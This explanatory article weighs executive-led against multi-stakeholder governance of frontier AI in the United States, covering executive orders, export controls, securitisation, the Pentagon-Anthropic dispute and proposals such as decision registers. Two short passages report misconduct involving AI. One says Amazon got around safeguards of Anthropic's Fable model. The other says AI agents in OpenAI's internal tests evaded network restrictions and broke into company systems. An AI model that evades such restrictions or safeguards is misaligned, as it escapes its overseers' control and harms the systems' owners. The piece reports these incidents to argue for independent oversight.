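# Executive-Led or Multi-Stakeholder Governance of Advanced AI

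## What the two sides disagree about

The governance of advanced AI consists of the rules and institutions that determine how companies may build, test, release and export frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best ones available. People disagree about whether a president or cabinet should make those rules through agencies that answer to them, or whether a wider group should, including legislatures, courts, states, companies, independent experts and the public. They also disagree about whether the main danger is that a rival country will pull ahead or that AI will harm the people who use it or live with its effects.

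American politics tends to pair presidential control with national security and legislation with public safety. These pairings are not logically necessary, and US policy since 2018 includes an example of every combination.

### Who decides

In executive-led governance, a head of government and the agencies they direct make the rules for AI, mostly without new legislation. In multi-stakeholder governance, legislatures, courts, states, companies, independent experts, civil society and affected people hold a recognised share of the rule-making power or a right to be heard.

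The word "multi-stakeholder" comes from the study of international institutions and the internet. Taggart and Abraham, who trace its spread in global governance, describe a norm that everyone who affects a public problem, or is affected by it, should take part in addressing it. Practitioners have never agreed on how much this requires. Some mean that all parties take part on an equal footing, while others mean that one party decides after consulting the rest. The difference matters in the American case because almost any president can claim to have consulted. When President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, he told agencies to take account of the views of industry, academia, civil society, labour unions and foreign allies, though only "as feasible" (the full text is in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in AGORA's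 online archive of AI policy). The order required consultation but was still executive-led, because none of those groups could block anything in it.

Advocates can demand a wider say in AI governance without opposing government control of AI. In September 2026, a coalition of advocates wrote to President Donald Trump about his administration's framework for reviewing frontier models before release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's efforts on safety and innovation. The signatories object to the framework being confidential, and ask Trump to publish it and develop it in the open.

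### What the main danger is

In the national-security framing, AI is mainly a strategic asset or weapon in rivalry between states. Trump expressed this framing in Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which says US policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The same sentence lists human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as purposes, so the order is not only about rivalry. But Trump used the word "dominance" again that December at the opening of Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

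In the public-safety framing, AI is mainly a product or system that can harm the public, and its makers should test it, report on it and be accountable for it. Biden's order opens with a list of such harms: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and, last, risks to national security.

The same hazard can be framed as a matter of rivalry or of public safety. Biden's order, for example, singled out models that could help non-experts make biological weapons. An official focused on rivalry will ask how to keep such a model away from an adversary, and perhaps how to use it first, while one focused on public safety will ask whether the developer tested it, who saw the results and who pays if something goes wrong.

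The vocabulary makes the two framings easy to confuse. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an "apparent shift" in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. The meanings of these words vary even more between countries. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which terms cluster within fifteen words of one another in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely tied to "health" in the European Union's texts, and to "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely tied to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name.

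That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, since word clusters show how officials write, not what they enforce. The US results are also out of date, because privacy, education and employment, which were among the most prominent terms, are used in Biden's order but not in Order 14179.

### Securitisation

Securitisation theory links what people fear to who gets to decide. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars whose main statement is the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

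Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes securitisation as a process in which an actor with authority, typically a government or an elite, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survival faces an existential threat. This "referent object" is often the state, but it can be an economy, a culture or the climate. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the actor can take emergency measures that ordinary procedure would not allow. If not, the declaration remains only a "securitising move". Traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, but governments treat road deaths as a matter of ordinary policy and have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

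A securitised threat can still be real. Some critics of the Copenhagen School think climate change is so dangerous that governments *should* securitise it. The public-safety side can make securitising moves too. Guo and Zhang count warnings of existential risk from AI among them. When someone warns that AI could wipe out humanity, the referent object is humanity as a whole rather than the nation.

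Securitization theory is weakest in its account of the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, finds no agreed test for when an audience has accepted a threat, and notes that several audiences may matter at once. It discusses a study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair won the vote in Parliament but failed to win over the public. In US AI policy, a president who already holds a power under an old statute needs no new vote, so it's hard to say whose acceptance counts. The political scientist Thierry Balzacq, among others, drops the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics. That version of the theory fits AI better, because much of the security policy on AI has been made through existing export-control law and agency rules.

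*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies a similar argument to American AI policy. It argues that once officials equate leadership in AI with national security, policy choices with several legitimate answers become "binary questions of national survival", and the case against regulation becomes almost irresistible. As evidence, it cites filings that companies including Anthropic and Amazon sent the government in 2025 about its planned AI strategy. These filings show that companies adopted the language of security, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies believed, since anyone lobbying an administration committed to "dominance" would probably write that way. Security arguments can also produce regulation, such as export controls on AI chips, which are among the heaviest rules the industry faces.

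### Four combinations

| | Mainly about rivalry between states | Mainly about harm to the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive-led** | Order 14179 (2025); the Commerce Department's AI diffusion framework (2025) | Order 14110 (2023) |
| **Multi-stakeholder** | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025); state AI laws |

Order 14110 belongs in the top right, with a qualification. Biden issued it without a vote in Congress, and most of it told federal agencies what to do. Its eight guiding principles cover safety and security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. One part bound private companies by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department on their training runs, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the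 results of red-teaming (structured testing for flaws and dangerous abilities). Until the department set its own criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial supply for national defence, to impose that reporting duty. He based a related rule on foreign customers of American cloud computing on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. The binding parts of an order largely about public safety therefore relied on security law. A president who wants to regulate companies without new legislation needs existing legal authority, and Congress has granted a good deal of it through security statutes.

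Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which fills just over a page of the Federal Register. It gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy.

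The positions in the table do not follow party lines. The Biden administration issued the diffusion framework, a broad set of export controls on advanced AI. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) dates it to 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, and criticises it for using computing power as a proxy for danger. The framework rested on the Export Control Reform Act, a security policy that involved several institutions. Both chambers of Congress passed it in 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, the president signed it, and the Commerce Department works within its terms. The table's remaining cell contains the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed to make online platforms remove sexual images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, and the AI laws that several states have passed.

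Making law by statute is only loosely "multi-stakeholder" in the sense scholars of global governance use, because companies and civil society have no vote in Congress. But they can testify at hearings, read published bills and lobby elected members, which amounts to a right to be heard.

### The legal tools

Seven instruments recur in the dispute. The speeds below are typical, and exceptions exist in every row.

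| Tool | Who can make it | How fast | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order: a president's written directive, mostly to agencies | The president | Days to months | The same or a later president; courts; Congress in many cases |
| Export control: a limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad or releasing them to foreign nationals | The Commerce Department, under a statute | Days for one company, months for a general rule | The department; the president; Congress; courts |
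| Procurement rule: a condition on selling to the government | The White House budget office and the agencies that buy | Weeks to months | The same offices; Congress; courts |
| Voluntary pledge: a public promise by companies | Companies, often at a government's request | Days to weeks | Any company that walks away |
| Statute: a law passed by Congress | Congress with the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Months to years | A later Congress; courts, if it is unconstitutional |
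| State law | A state legislature and governor | Months | The same legislature; Congress, through pre-emption (federal law displacing state law); courts |
| Court review: a judge's ruling on whether a measure is lawful | A judge, once someone with standing sues | Days for a temporary block, years for a final ruling | A higher court; Congress, if the ruling interprets a statute |

The Constitution does not mention executive orders. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal force only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. The budget office circulates a draft, agencies comment on it, commonly over three or more rounds, and Justice Department lawyers check its legality. But all of these officials work for the president, who faces no legal penalty for skipping the steps.

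A later president can easily undo an executive order, but Congress has a harder time. It can pass a bill to override an order that rests on delegated power, but if the president vetoes the bill, enacting it takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress cannot directly revoke an order that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the president alone, though it can still try to withhold funding, as the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President’s constitutional powers to issue executive orders* points out.

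Opponents of a presidential order usually sue the agency that carries it out, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the main statute on agency procedure does not let people challenge the president's own actions directly. Judges then often apply a test from the 1952 case in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. Under that test, presidential power is strongest where Congress has authorised the act, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where Congress has opposed it. People who want to enforce Order 14179 cannot rely on the order itself, because it ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

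Procurement rules and export controls can change almost as quickly. Order 14179 gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies buy and use AI. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the diffusion framework, which was four months old.

Pledges are even quicker to make and easier to abandon. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release, and eight more joined that September. Breaking such a promise would not violate any AI statute. How voluntary a pledge is depends on what else the government can do to a company that declines to make it.

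The main federal steps in the dispute since 2023 have all been executive acts or pledges, with no statute among them:

- **October 2023:** Biden signs Order 14110, which Trump repeals in January 2025.
- **January 2025:** Trump signs Order 14179, making AI dominance federal policy.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan that Order 14179 called for.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs Order 14365, directing agencies to challenge state AI laws.
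- **June 2026:** Trump signs Order 14409, inviting developers to let the government examine new frontier models before release.
- **September 2026:** AI companies and Trump sign a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI, whatever its capability.

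## The case for control by the executive

Supporters of executive-led governance make their case piecemeal, in presidential documents, newsletters and posts on X, and they often mix arguments that depend on different premises. Two of the arguments, about speed and secrecy, date back to 1788, when Alexander Hamilton used them to urge New Yorkers to ratify a Constitution with a single president.

In *Federalist 70*, Hamilton called "energy in the Executive" a leading feature of good government, and the first benefit he listed was protection against foreign attack. He thought this energy came from unity, because "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" are more typical of one man than of any larger number.

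But Hamilton was arguing against a plural executive, such as a pair of consuls or a president tied to a council, not against Congress. In the same essay, he praises statesmen who want a single executive alongside a numerous legislature, and he credits the legislature with deliberation, wisdom and the confidence of the people. He therefore gives good reasons for one person to carry out AI policy, but few for that person to write it.

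### Speed

AI capabilities change within months. A dangerous model or a rival's breakthrough may require a response within days, but passing a statute takes months or years. Supporters of executive control argue that only the executive can act in time, so it should have the power to do so.

The Trump administration mostly uses this argument for a different purpose, to speed up the adoption of AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, blames earlier administrations for slowing adoption and tells military and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". It replaced Biden's memorandum on the same subject. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes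 the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

In a January 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon asks for systems whose components the military can replace at "commercial velocity", citing an "AI arms race". Singh (2026) objects in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the Pentagon assumes this race exists without arguing for it. If the assumption is wrong, much of the hurry is unnecessary.

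Defenders can reply that some emergencies don't depend on a race. If a new model lets criminals shut down hospital networks, someone has to act quickly whichever country is ahead. This is the most convincing use of the argument, but it supports giving the executive emergency powers much more than it supports letting the executive write the ordinary rules on testing and reporting. A delay of a few months in those rules usually does little harm, and a rule that the next president repeals is expensive for companies.

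### Secret intelligence

One argument for executive control is that the people who can see the evidence should make the decision. How dangerous a model is depends partly on what foreign governments and criminals could do with it. The executive's agencies hold much of the relevant knowledge, which is classified, and state legislators, outside experts and most judges lack access to it.

The White House plan tells agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It also asks CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to work with agencies that understand cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to evaluate frontier models. Memorandum 11 provides for a classified annex and directs defence and intelligence officials to write testing methods at "appropriate classification levels".

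One objection is that the government lacks some of the most important information, because the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that trained it. This helps explain why the plan has CAISI test models "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and asks agencies to recruit leading AI researchers.

Secrecy can also keep unwelcome advice from the person who decides. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of other Manhattan Project scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The petition went up through the project's chain of command and never reached Truman. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, rejects the Manhattan Project as a model for AI partly because of this culture of secrecy.

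Supporters of executive control reply that some secrecy protects the public, since a full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. That justifies hiding the details of a test, but it is a weaker reason to hide the rules officials follow when they review a model. The advocates who wrote to Trump in September 2026 wanted him to publish those rules.

### One national rule

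A company sells the same model in every state. If fifty legislatures write different rules, the company must comply with all of them or build its model to meet the strictest, and the cost falls hardest on small firms. The country therefore needs a single rule, and the president can issue one sooner than Congress can.

The White House plan supports a fairly mild version of this position. It directs agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related funding, but says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. Trump went further five months later by challenging state AI laws in Executive Order 14365.

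But this is an argument for national law, which Congress makes. A presidential order can displace a state statute only if it is backed by an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Trump implicitly accepted this in Order 14365, which directs his advisers to draft a bill that would pre-empt state laws. Even where executive policy makes rules uniform across states, a new president can change them, as companies found when Trump repealed Biden's order.

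In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Defenders of executive control could argue that the president must fill the gap because Congress is slow, but on this issue the Senate did act. The vote doesn't settle what the law allows.

### An elected official whom voters can blame

When many institutions share a decision, each can blame the others if it goes wrong. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Federalist No. 70* summarises Hamilton's argument that the people would watch a single executive "more narrowly" than a group. Memorandum 11 makes a modern version of this argument. It describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process, through civilian and military leaders, to the people who carry out missions. It holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties when their organisations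 use AI.

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute extends the argument beyond the military in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. He argues that a democratic state has a legitimacy that companies lack, because it exists to serve all of its people and answers to them, while companies exist to sell products and earn returns for investors.

However, voters can only blame a president for decisions they know about. This argument is in tension with the previous one about intelligence, because the more a decision depends on classified evidence, the harder it is for anyone outside government to judge it. Elections are also a limited check, since voters choose a president on many issues at once and a second-term president cannot run again. Memorandum 11 gives people no other way to hold officials to its promises. Like Order 14179, it creates no enforceable rights, and *White House Publishes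 National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

Defenders of executive control can fairly reply that nobody elects a technology company's board. Accountability is therefore a strong argument for preferring the executive to companies, but a much weaker one for preferring it to Congress, which voters also elect.

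### No private veto over national defence

The elected government decides how the armed forces fight. If a supplier can switch off or restrict a system that soldiers depend on, the supplier takes over part of that decision, so no supplier should have that power.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made this case in early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over its refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quotes Luckey's post at length. Luckey asks whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military, and argues that even restrictions that seem simple involve policy questions. For example, if a contract bans autonomous weapons with an exception for defence, someone must decide what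 counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive, and the company gets a say in those decisions because the ban is a contract term.

Memorandum 11 turned this argument into policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military relies on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. According to Fudan University, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis ties the rule on disabling systems directly to the Anthropic dispute.

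Critics answer that a company that declines to sell something has not vetoed anything. In a March 2026 episode, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says, against Luckey, that Anthropic's contract did not let it cut the military off suddenly, and that the government later accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic (Wiblin, 2026). He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll lacks the authority of an election, but it makes it harder to present the Pentagon's position as simply the will of the people.

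Dean Ball, whom the Hoover Institution identifies as the AI Action Plan's primary staff drafter, agrees with part of the Pentagon's position. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes him accepting that companies probably shouldn't set policy limits on the military and that the Pentagon could reasonably have cancelled its contract with Anthropic. He objects to the Pentagon's next step, threatening Anthropic with a supply-chain-risk designation, which is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Ball thinks the government is thereby telling every investor and company to accept its terms or lose their business.

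If only one or two companies can build the best models, a refusal to sell could still leave the military without an equivalent. As a remedy, Memorandum 11 warns against "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to buy from several. A government with several suppliers can reject terms it dislikes without punishing anyone. The argument therefore justifies a rule against hidden off-switches in military systems, but it doesn't apply to the models that companies sell to everyone else.

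### Three kinds of executive-led policy

People who favour a strong role for the president can want different things. Some want the executive to remove regulation so that American companies win the AI race, some want it to control who can use dangerous models, and others want the state to build advanced AI itself.

David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, became the best-known advocate of clearing away regulation. He signed the Action Plan with the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" in the White House (2025) announcement. The plan directs agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission began under Biden. It says the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally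 up to the developer". Under the plan, the executive controls other regulators more than it controls AI, and companies make most of the decisions.

The Action Plan remains the administration's general strategy, but the White House no longer leaves every release to the developer. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals, and anyone outside the United States, from using Anthropic's new model Fable. According to a New York Times column by Ross Douthat, which also ran in The Straits Times as *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), Amazon found a way around some of the model's safeguards, someone told the White House, and officials judged Anthropic's response inadequate. Anthropic treated the restriction as a requirement to shut the model down. Douthat finds it ironic that a White House that favours free markets had twice used "heavy-handed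 regulatory weapons" against a leading American AI company.

Controlling access to dangerous models was already a minor theme of the Action Plan, which called for testing frontier models for national-security risks and enforcing export controls on chips more tightly. By mid-2026 it had become a working policy that included the voluntary reviews under Order 14409. The Fable restriction showed what officials could do when they were dissatisfied. Someone can consistently support this policy while opposing most other regulation, but unlike deregulation, it requires capable testers and the legal power to stop a release.

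The idea of a state-run project gained attention in 2024. In the essay series "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the US government would take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by about 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence or keep its secrets from China. In his view, the project need not mean formal nationalisation, and might look more like the Pentagon's relationship with a large defence contractor. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The commission asked Congress to establish and fund the program, so even this plan for a state project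 began with legislation.

Congress has not created one. Officials continue to invoke the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and his department posted that AI is "the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. But the government still buys its frontier models from private companies. Memorandum 11 allows agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products are unsuitable, and includes plans for secure computing facilities and a range for testing national-security uses. These measures add to the commercial industry but fall far short of replacing it.

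Some of the interest in public ownership now comes from within the AI industry and from the left. Wroe quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues from the left that the government should expropriate AI companies, partly because they are becoming embedded in the security state. If public ownership left fewer developers, there could be fewer chances for someone to release a dangerous system recklessly. But a single state project would give whoever controlled it enormous power, and might prompt other governments to speed up their own projects.

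### If AI is comparable to a nuclear weapon

Thompson's own argument is different from Luckey's and, as Thompson says, more "brutal". It doesn't depend on elections or on what a contract allows:

1. International law works only where someone has the power to enforce it, so what states can do ultimately depends on force.
2. Nuclear weapons change that balance. The United States can bomb Iran, but it can't safely do the same to North Korea.
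3. AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A company that keeps the final say over such a technology is building a power base that could rival the US military.
5. The United States will not tolerate that, so Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

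Thompson concedes that current models are nowhere near rivalling the military, so the argument is about where AI is heading. The economics writer Noah Smith reaches the same conclusion in Noahpinion from the idea that a state must have a monopoly on force. Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs, and Smith thinks a private company that controls superintelligence would in effect be a warlord. Writing in June, Douthat relies less on the nuclear comparison and expects escalating struggles because AI offers so much power. Douthat thinks these could lead to nationalisation "in all but name" or to a corporate takeover of government.

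Wiblin accepts that Thompson may have correctly predicted how powerful governments behave, but objects that Thompson's claim that "might makes right" confuses predicting that behaviour with justifying it. Wiblin adds that the theory doesn't explain the government's conduct well. If officials had really feared private nuclear weapons, they would have made rules for the whole industry, guarded against theft and asked Congress for new powers. Instead they singled out the company that had worked most closely with them.

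That second reply is slightly weaker than it was in March, because the administration has begun to act more as the nuclear theory predicts. Order 14409 covers frontier developers in general, and Memorandum 11 directs agencies to help AI companies protect their technology and vet their staff. Congress, however, has passed no corresponding law.

Thompson's premises show at most that a private company should not have the final say, which falls short of a case for presidential control. Thompson wants new laws and stronger oversight, and would leave decisions about military AI to "a democratically elected President and Congress".

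### What the government did with the bomb

The Manhattan Project fits the case for executive action quite well. President Roosevelt approved it, the Army ran it from 1942, and only a few members of Congress knew what they were funding. It produced a working weapon in about three years, during a war in which Germany might have built one first.

The comparison with AI is much looser. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide operated plants for the Manhattan Project, but under government contract from the beginning, and the government never had to take the bomb from a private owner. AI companies built their models with private money and sell them to the public. A bomb also needs scarce material from huge plants, whereas anyone who steals a trained model can copy it like any other file. Gibbons cites two experts who find no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a general-purpose, improvable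 capability.

Gibbons does think the analogy is useful as a warning against giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Gibbons is similarly worried about the heads of AI companies, who can release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Moving that decision from Amodei or Altman to a president would make it more democratic but still leave one person in charge.

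After the war, Congress had to decide who would control the bomb. The War Department backed a bill that would have given the military a large role, and many atomic scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act put the programme under a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent and could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission had to keep a new joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed".

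Supporters of executive control can point out that the president kept the most important powers. The Act let Truman direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and presidents have decided on their use ever since. The Act also left little room for wide participation, since it made the government the owner of nearly all fissile material, imposed severe secrecy on atomic research and gave the states no real role. Congress passed it only after the bomb had destroyed two cities, so it is poor evidence that Congress can act before a disaster.

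But the Act undermines the argument that if the state must control a technology, the president must control it. Faced with an actual nuclear weapon, Congress chose state control but still divided the authority. In 1954, as civilian uses developed, it passed a second Atomic Energy Act that let private companies own and run reactors under licences from the commission.

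## The case for oversight by many parties

Congress divided control of nuclear weapons only among institutions in Washington. Supporters of multi-stakeholder governance want people much further from power to have a say in AI, including hospital staff, local officials, outside auditors and ordinary users. Their reasons don't all support the same arrangement.

### What outsiders know and what they are owed

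The engineers who build a model seldom watch people use it. A recruiter may notice that a hiring tool keeps rejecting good applicants from one part of town long before regulators do. Tewari and Hickok (2026), in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, summarise a February 2026 meeting where speakers described farmers asking chatbots about agriculture and patients asking about their health. People who work with victims of online harm said that those who see the damage have little real part in the forums that shape the rules. Tewari and Hickok conclude that governance can end up "technically sophisticated but socially thin".

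Their organisation, the Global Network Initiative, co-hosted the meeting, so their account is better evidence of what practitioners want than of how much practitioners' advice would improve the rules. The argument also covers only harms that appear in use. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to help design a pathogen, should be found before users encounter them. Specialised testing and classified knowledge matter more for these dangers, so the executive keeps its advantage there.

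A separate moral argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, even if they have no useful knowledge to offer. A surgeon knows far more than the patient but still needs the patient's consent. Nearly everyone bears some of the risk from AI, and no forum can seat them all, so someone has to represent them. Elected legislators and presidents already do this. The moral argument for including other parties is therefore strongest for people whom no American official represents. At the February meeting, speakers from Brazil, India and other countries rejected the assumption that their countries could simply adopt safety frameworks from richer ones.

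Who has a say in governing AI may also affect what gets built. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, argues that governments which see AI as a strategic asset steer its development towards institutions with security clearances, so weapons and intelligence tools crowd out work on health care and climate. He proposes that governments pay a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5%, into independent endowments for civilian AI. The mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much civilian work it has displaced, and the leading American models are still commercial products.

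### Second opinions

Several overseers can catch what one misses, provided they are independent. Suppose each of three reviewers misses half of a model's serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one flaw in eight will get past all three. But if they all rely on the same test results from the developer, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the second and third reviewers will add almost nothing.

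*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the power to stop a frontier AI project, gives the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The regulator let the manufacturer check much of its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. At NASA, by contrast, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software that could kill astronauts.

Their AI example, taken from a UN panel's brief, is an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. The incident shows the value of a second review, but not that the review must come from outside the company.

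### Rules that survive an election

Rules with broad support should last longer than one president's policy. The American record fits this so far. Biden's executive order on AI did not outlast his presidency, while the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 remains in force under a third administration.

But durable rules also preserve mistakes. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) describes how generative AI's rise in popularity in late 2022 surprised European officials who had already worked on AI policy for years. They adapted their AI Act in time, but he expects major updates to be harder now that it is law. A sunset clause, under which a rule lapses unless legislators renew it, would reduce this problem but make the law somewhat less certain.

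### Trust and adoption

Supporters also argue that people won't adopt AI unless they trust how it is governed. The evidence for this is mixed. In a Bentley-Gallup survey that Semafor reported in 2026, only 27% of Americans said they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Yet NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use of AI at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that use was rising while opinions of AI worsened, so many people evidently use AI despite distrusting it.

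However, more recent figures in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show that the share of adults who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July. The drop is too large to be explained by sampling error alone, but two readings are not enough to establish a trend.

Distrust may slow AI more through local politics than by making people use it less. Over the same months, the share of people opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Even among heavy users of AI, 60% were opposed. This supports giving communities a say in what companies build near them, but it doesn't show that shared oversight of the models would make anyone trust them more.

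### Polycentric governance

Polycentric governance is a system with several centres of authority that are partly independent but take account of one another. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas. Reformers saw the overlapping cities, water districts and police forces as chaos and wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that these separate bodies could work as a system if they competed, made contracts with one another and had somewhere to settle disputes, but that research was needed to establish whether they did so in a particular place.

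Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, did much of that research. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and other areas. They found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones that served similar neighbourhoods. But crime laboratories and radio communications were more efficient in areas with only a few providers.

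These results suggest dividing AI oversight by task. A few well-equipped centres could test models for dangerous abilities, while many local bodies could monitor what happens in schools, clinics and workplaces. The comparison with policing is imperfect because a police department's mistakes mostly affect its own area, while a company that releases a model in one state usually releases it everywhere.

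Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, adapt the idea more freely by proposing checks and balances among people, the state, businesses and advanced AI systems. They count AI systems as a fourth actor because of the systems' effects on society, without claiming that the systems are persons.

### Who can say no to an AI company

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a more practical version. They ask what each party could do without waiting for the others:

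- **Frontier AI companies** can publish who has the power to stop a training run or a release, and who can override that person.
- **Developers of open models** can publish records of their decisions. Independent supervision is harder for them, because once anyone can download a model there is no single company to supervise.
- **Legislatures** can attach conditions to the money they vote for government and military AI.
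- **Investors** can question companies, vote their shares or withhold money.
- **Hospitals, banks and other customers** can refuse to buy from a company that won't say who checked its system, and can name an employee with the power to overrule it.

Their main proposal for AI companies is a decision register. Before a company acts on an important decision, it would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. Afterwards it would record the outcome. The register would cover releases as well as earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. An independent supervisor would read all of it. The public would get a summary that named the person who decided but not the challengers, so that junior staff could object safely. Military programmes could classify the contents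 of a record but not its existence.

The register would also list every AI agent, meaning a system that keeps acting on an instruction without a person directing each step. Each would have a named owner, a stated purpose, an expiry date and only the permissions it needs.

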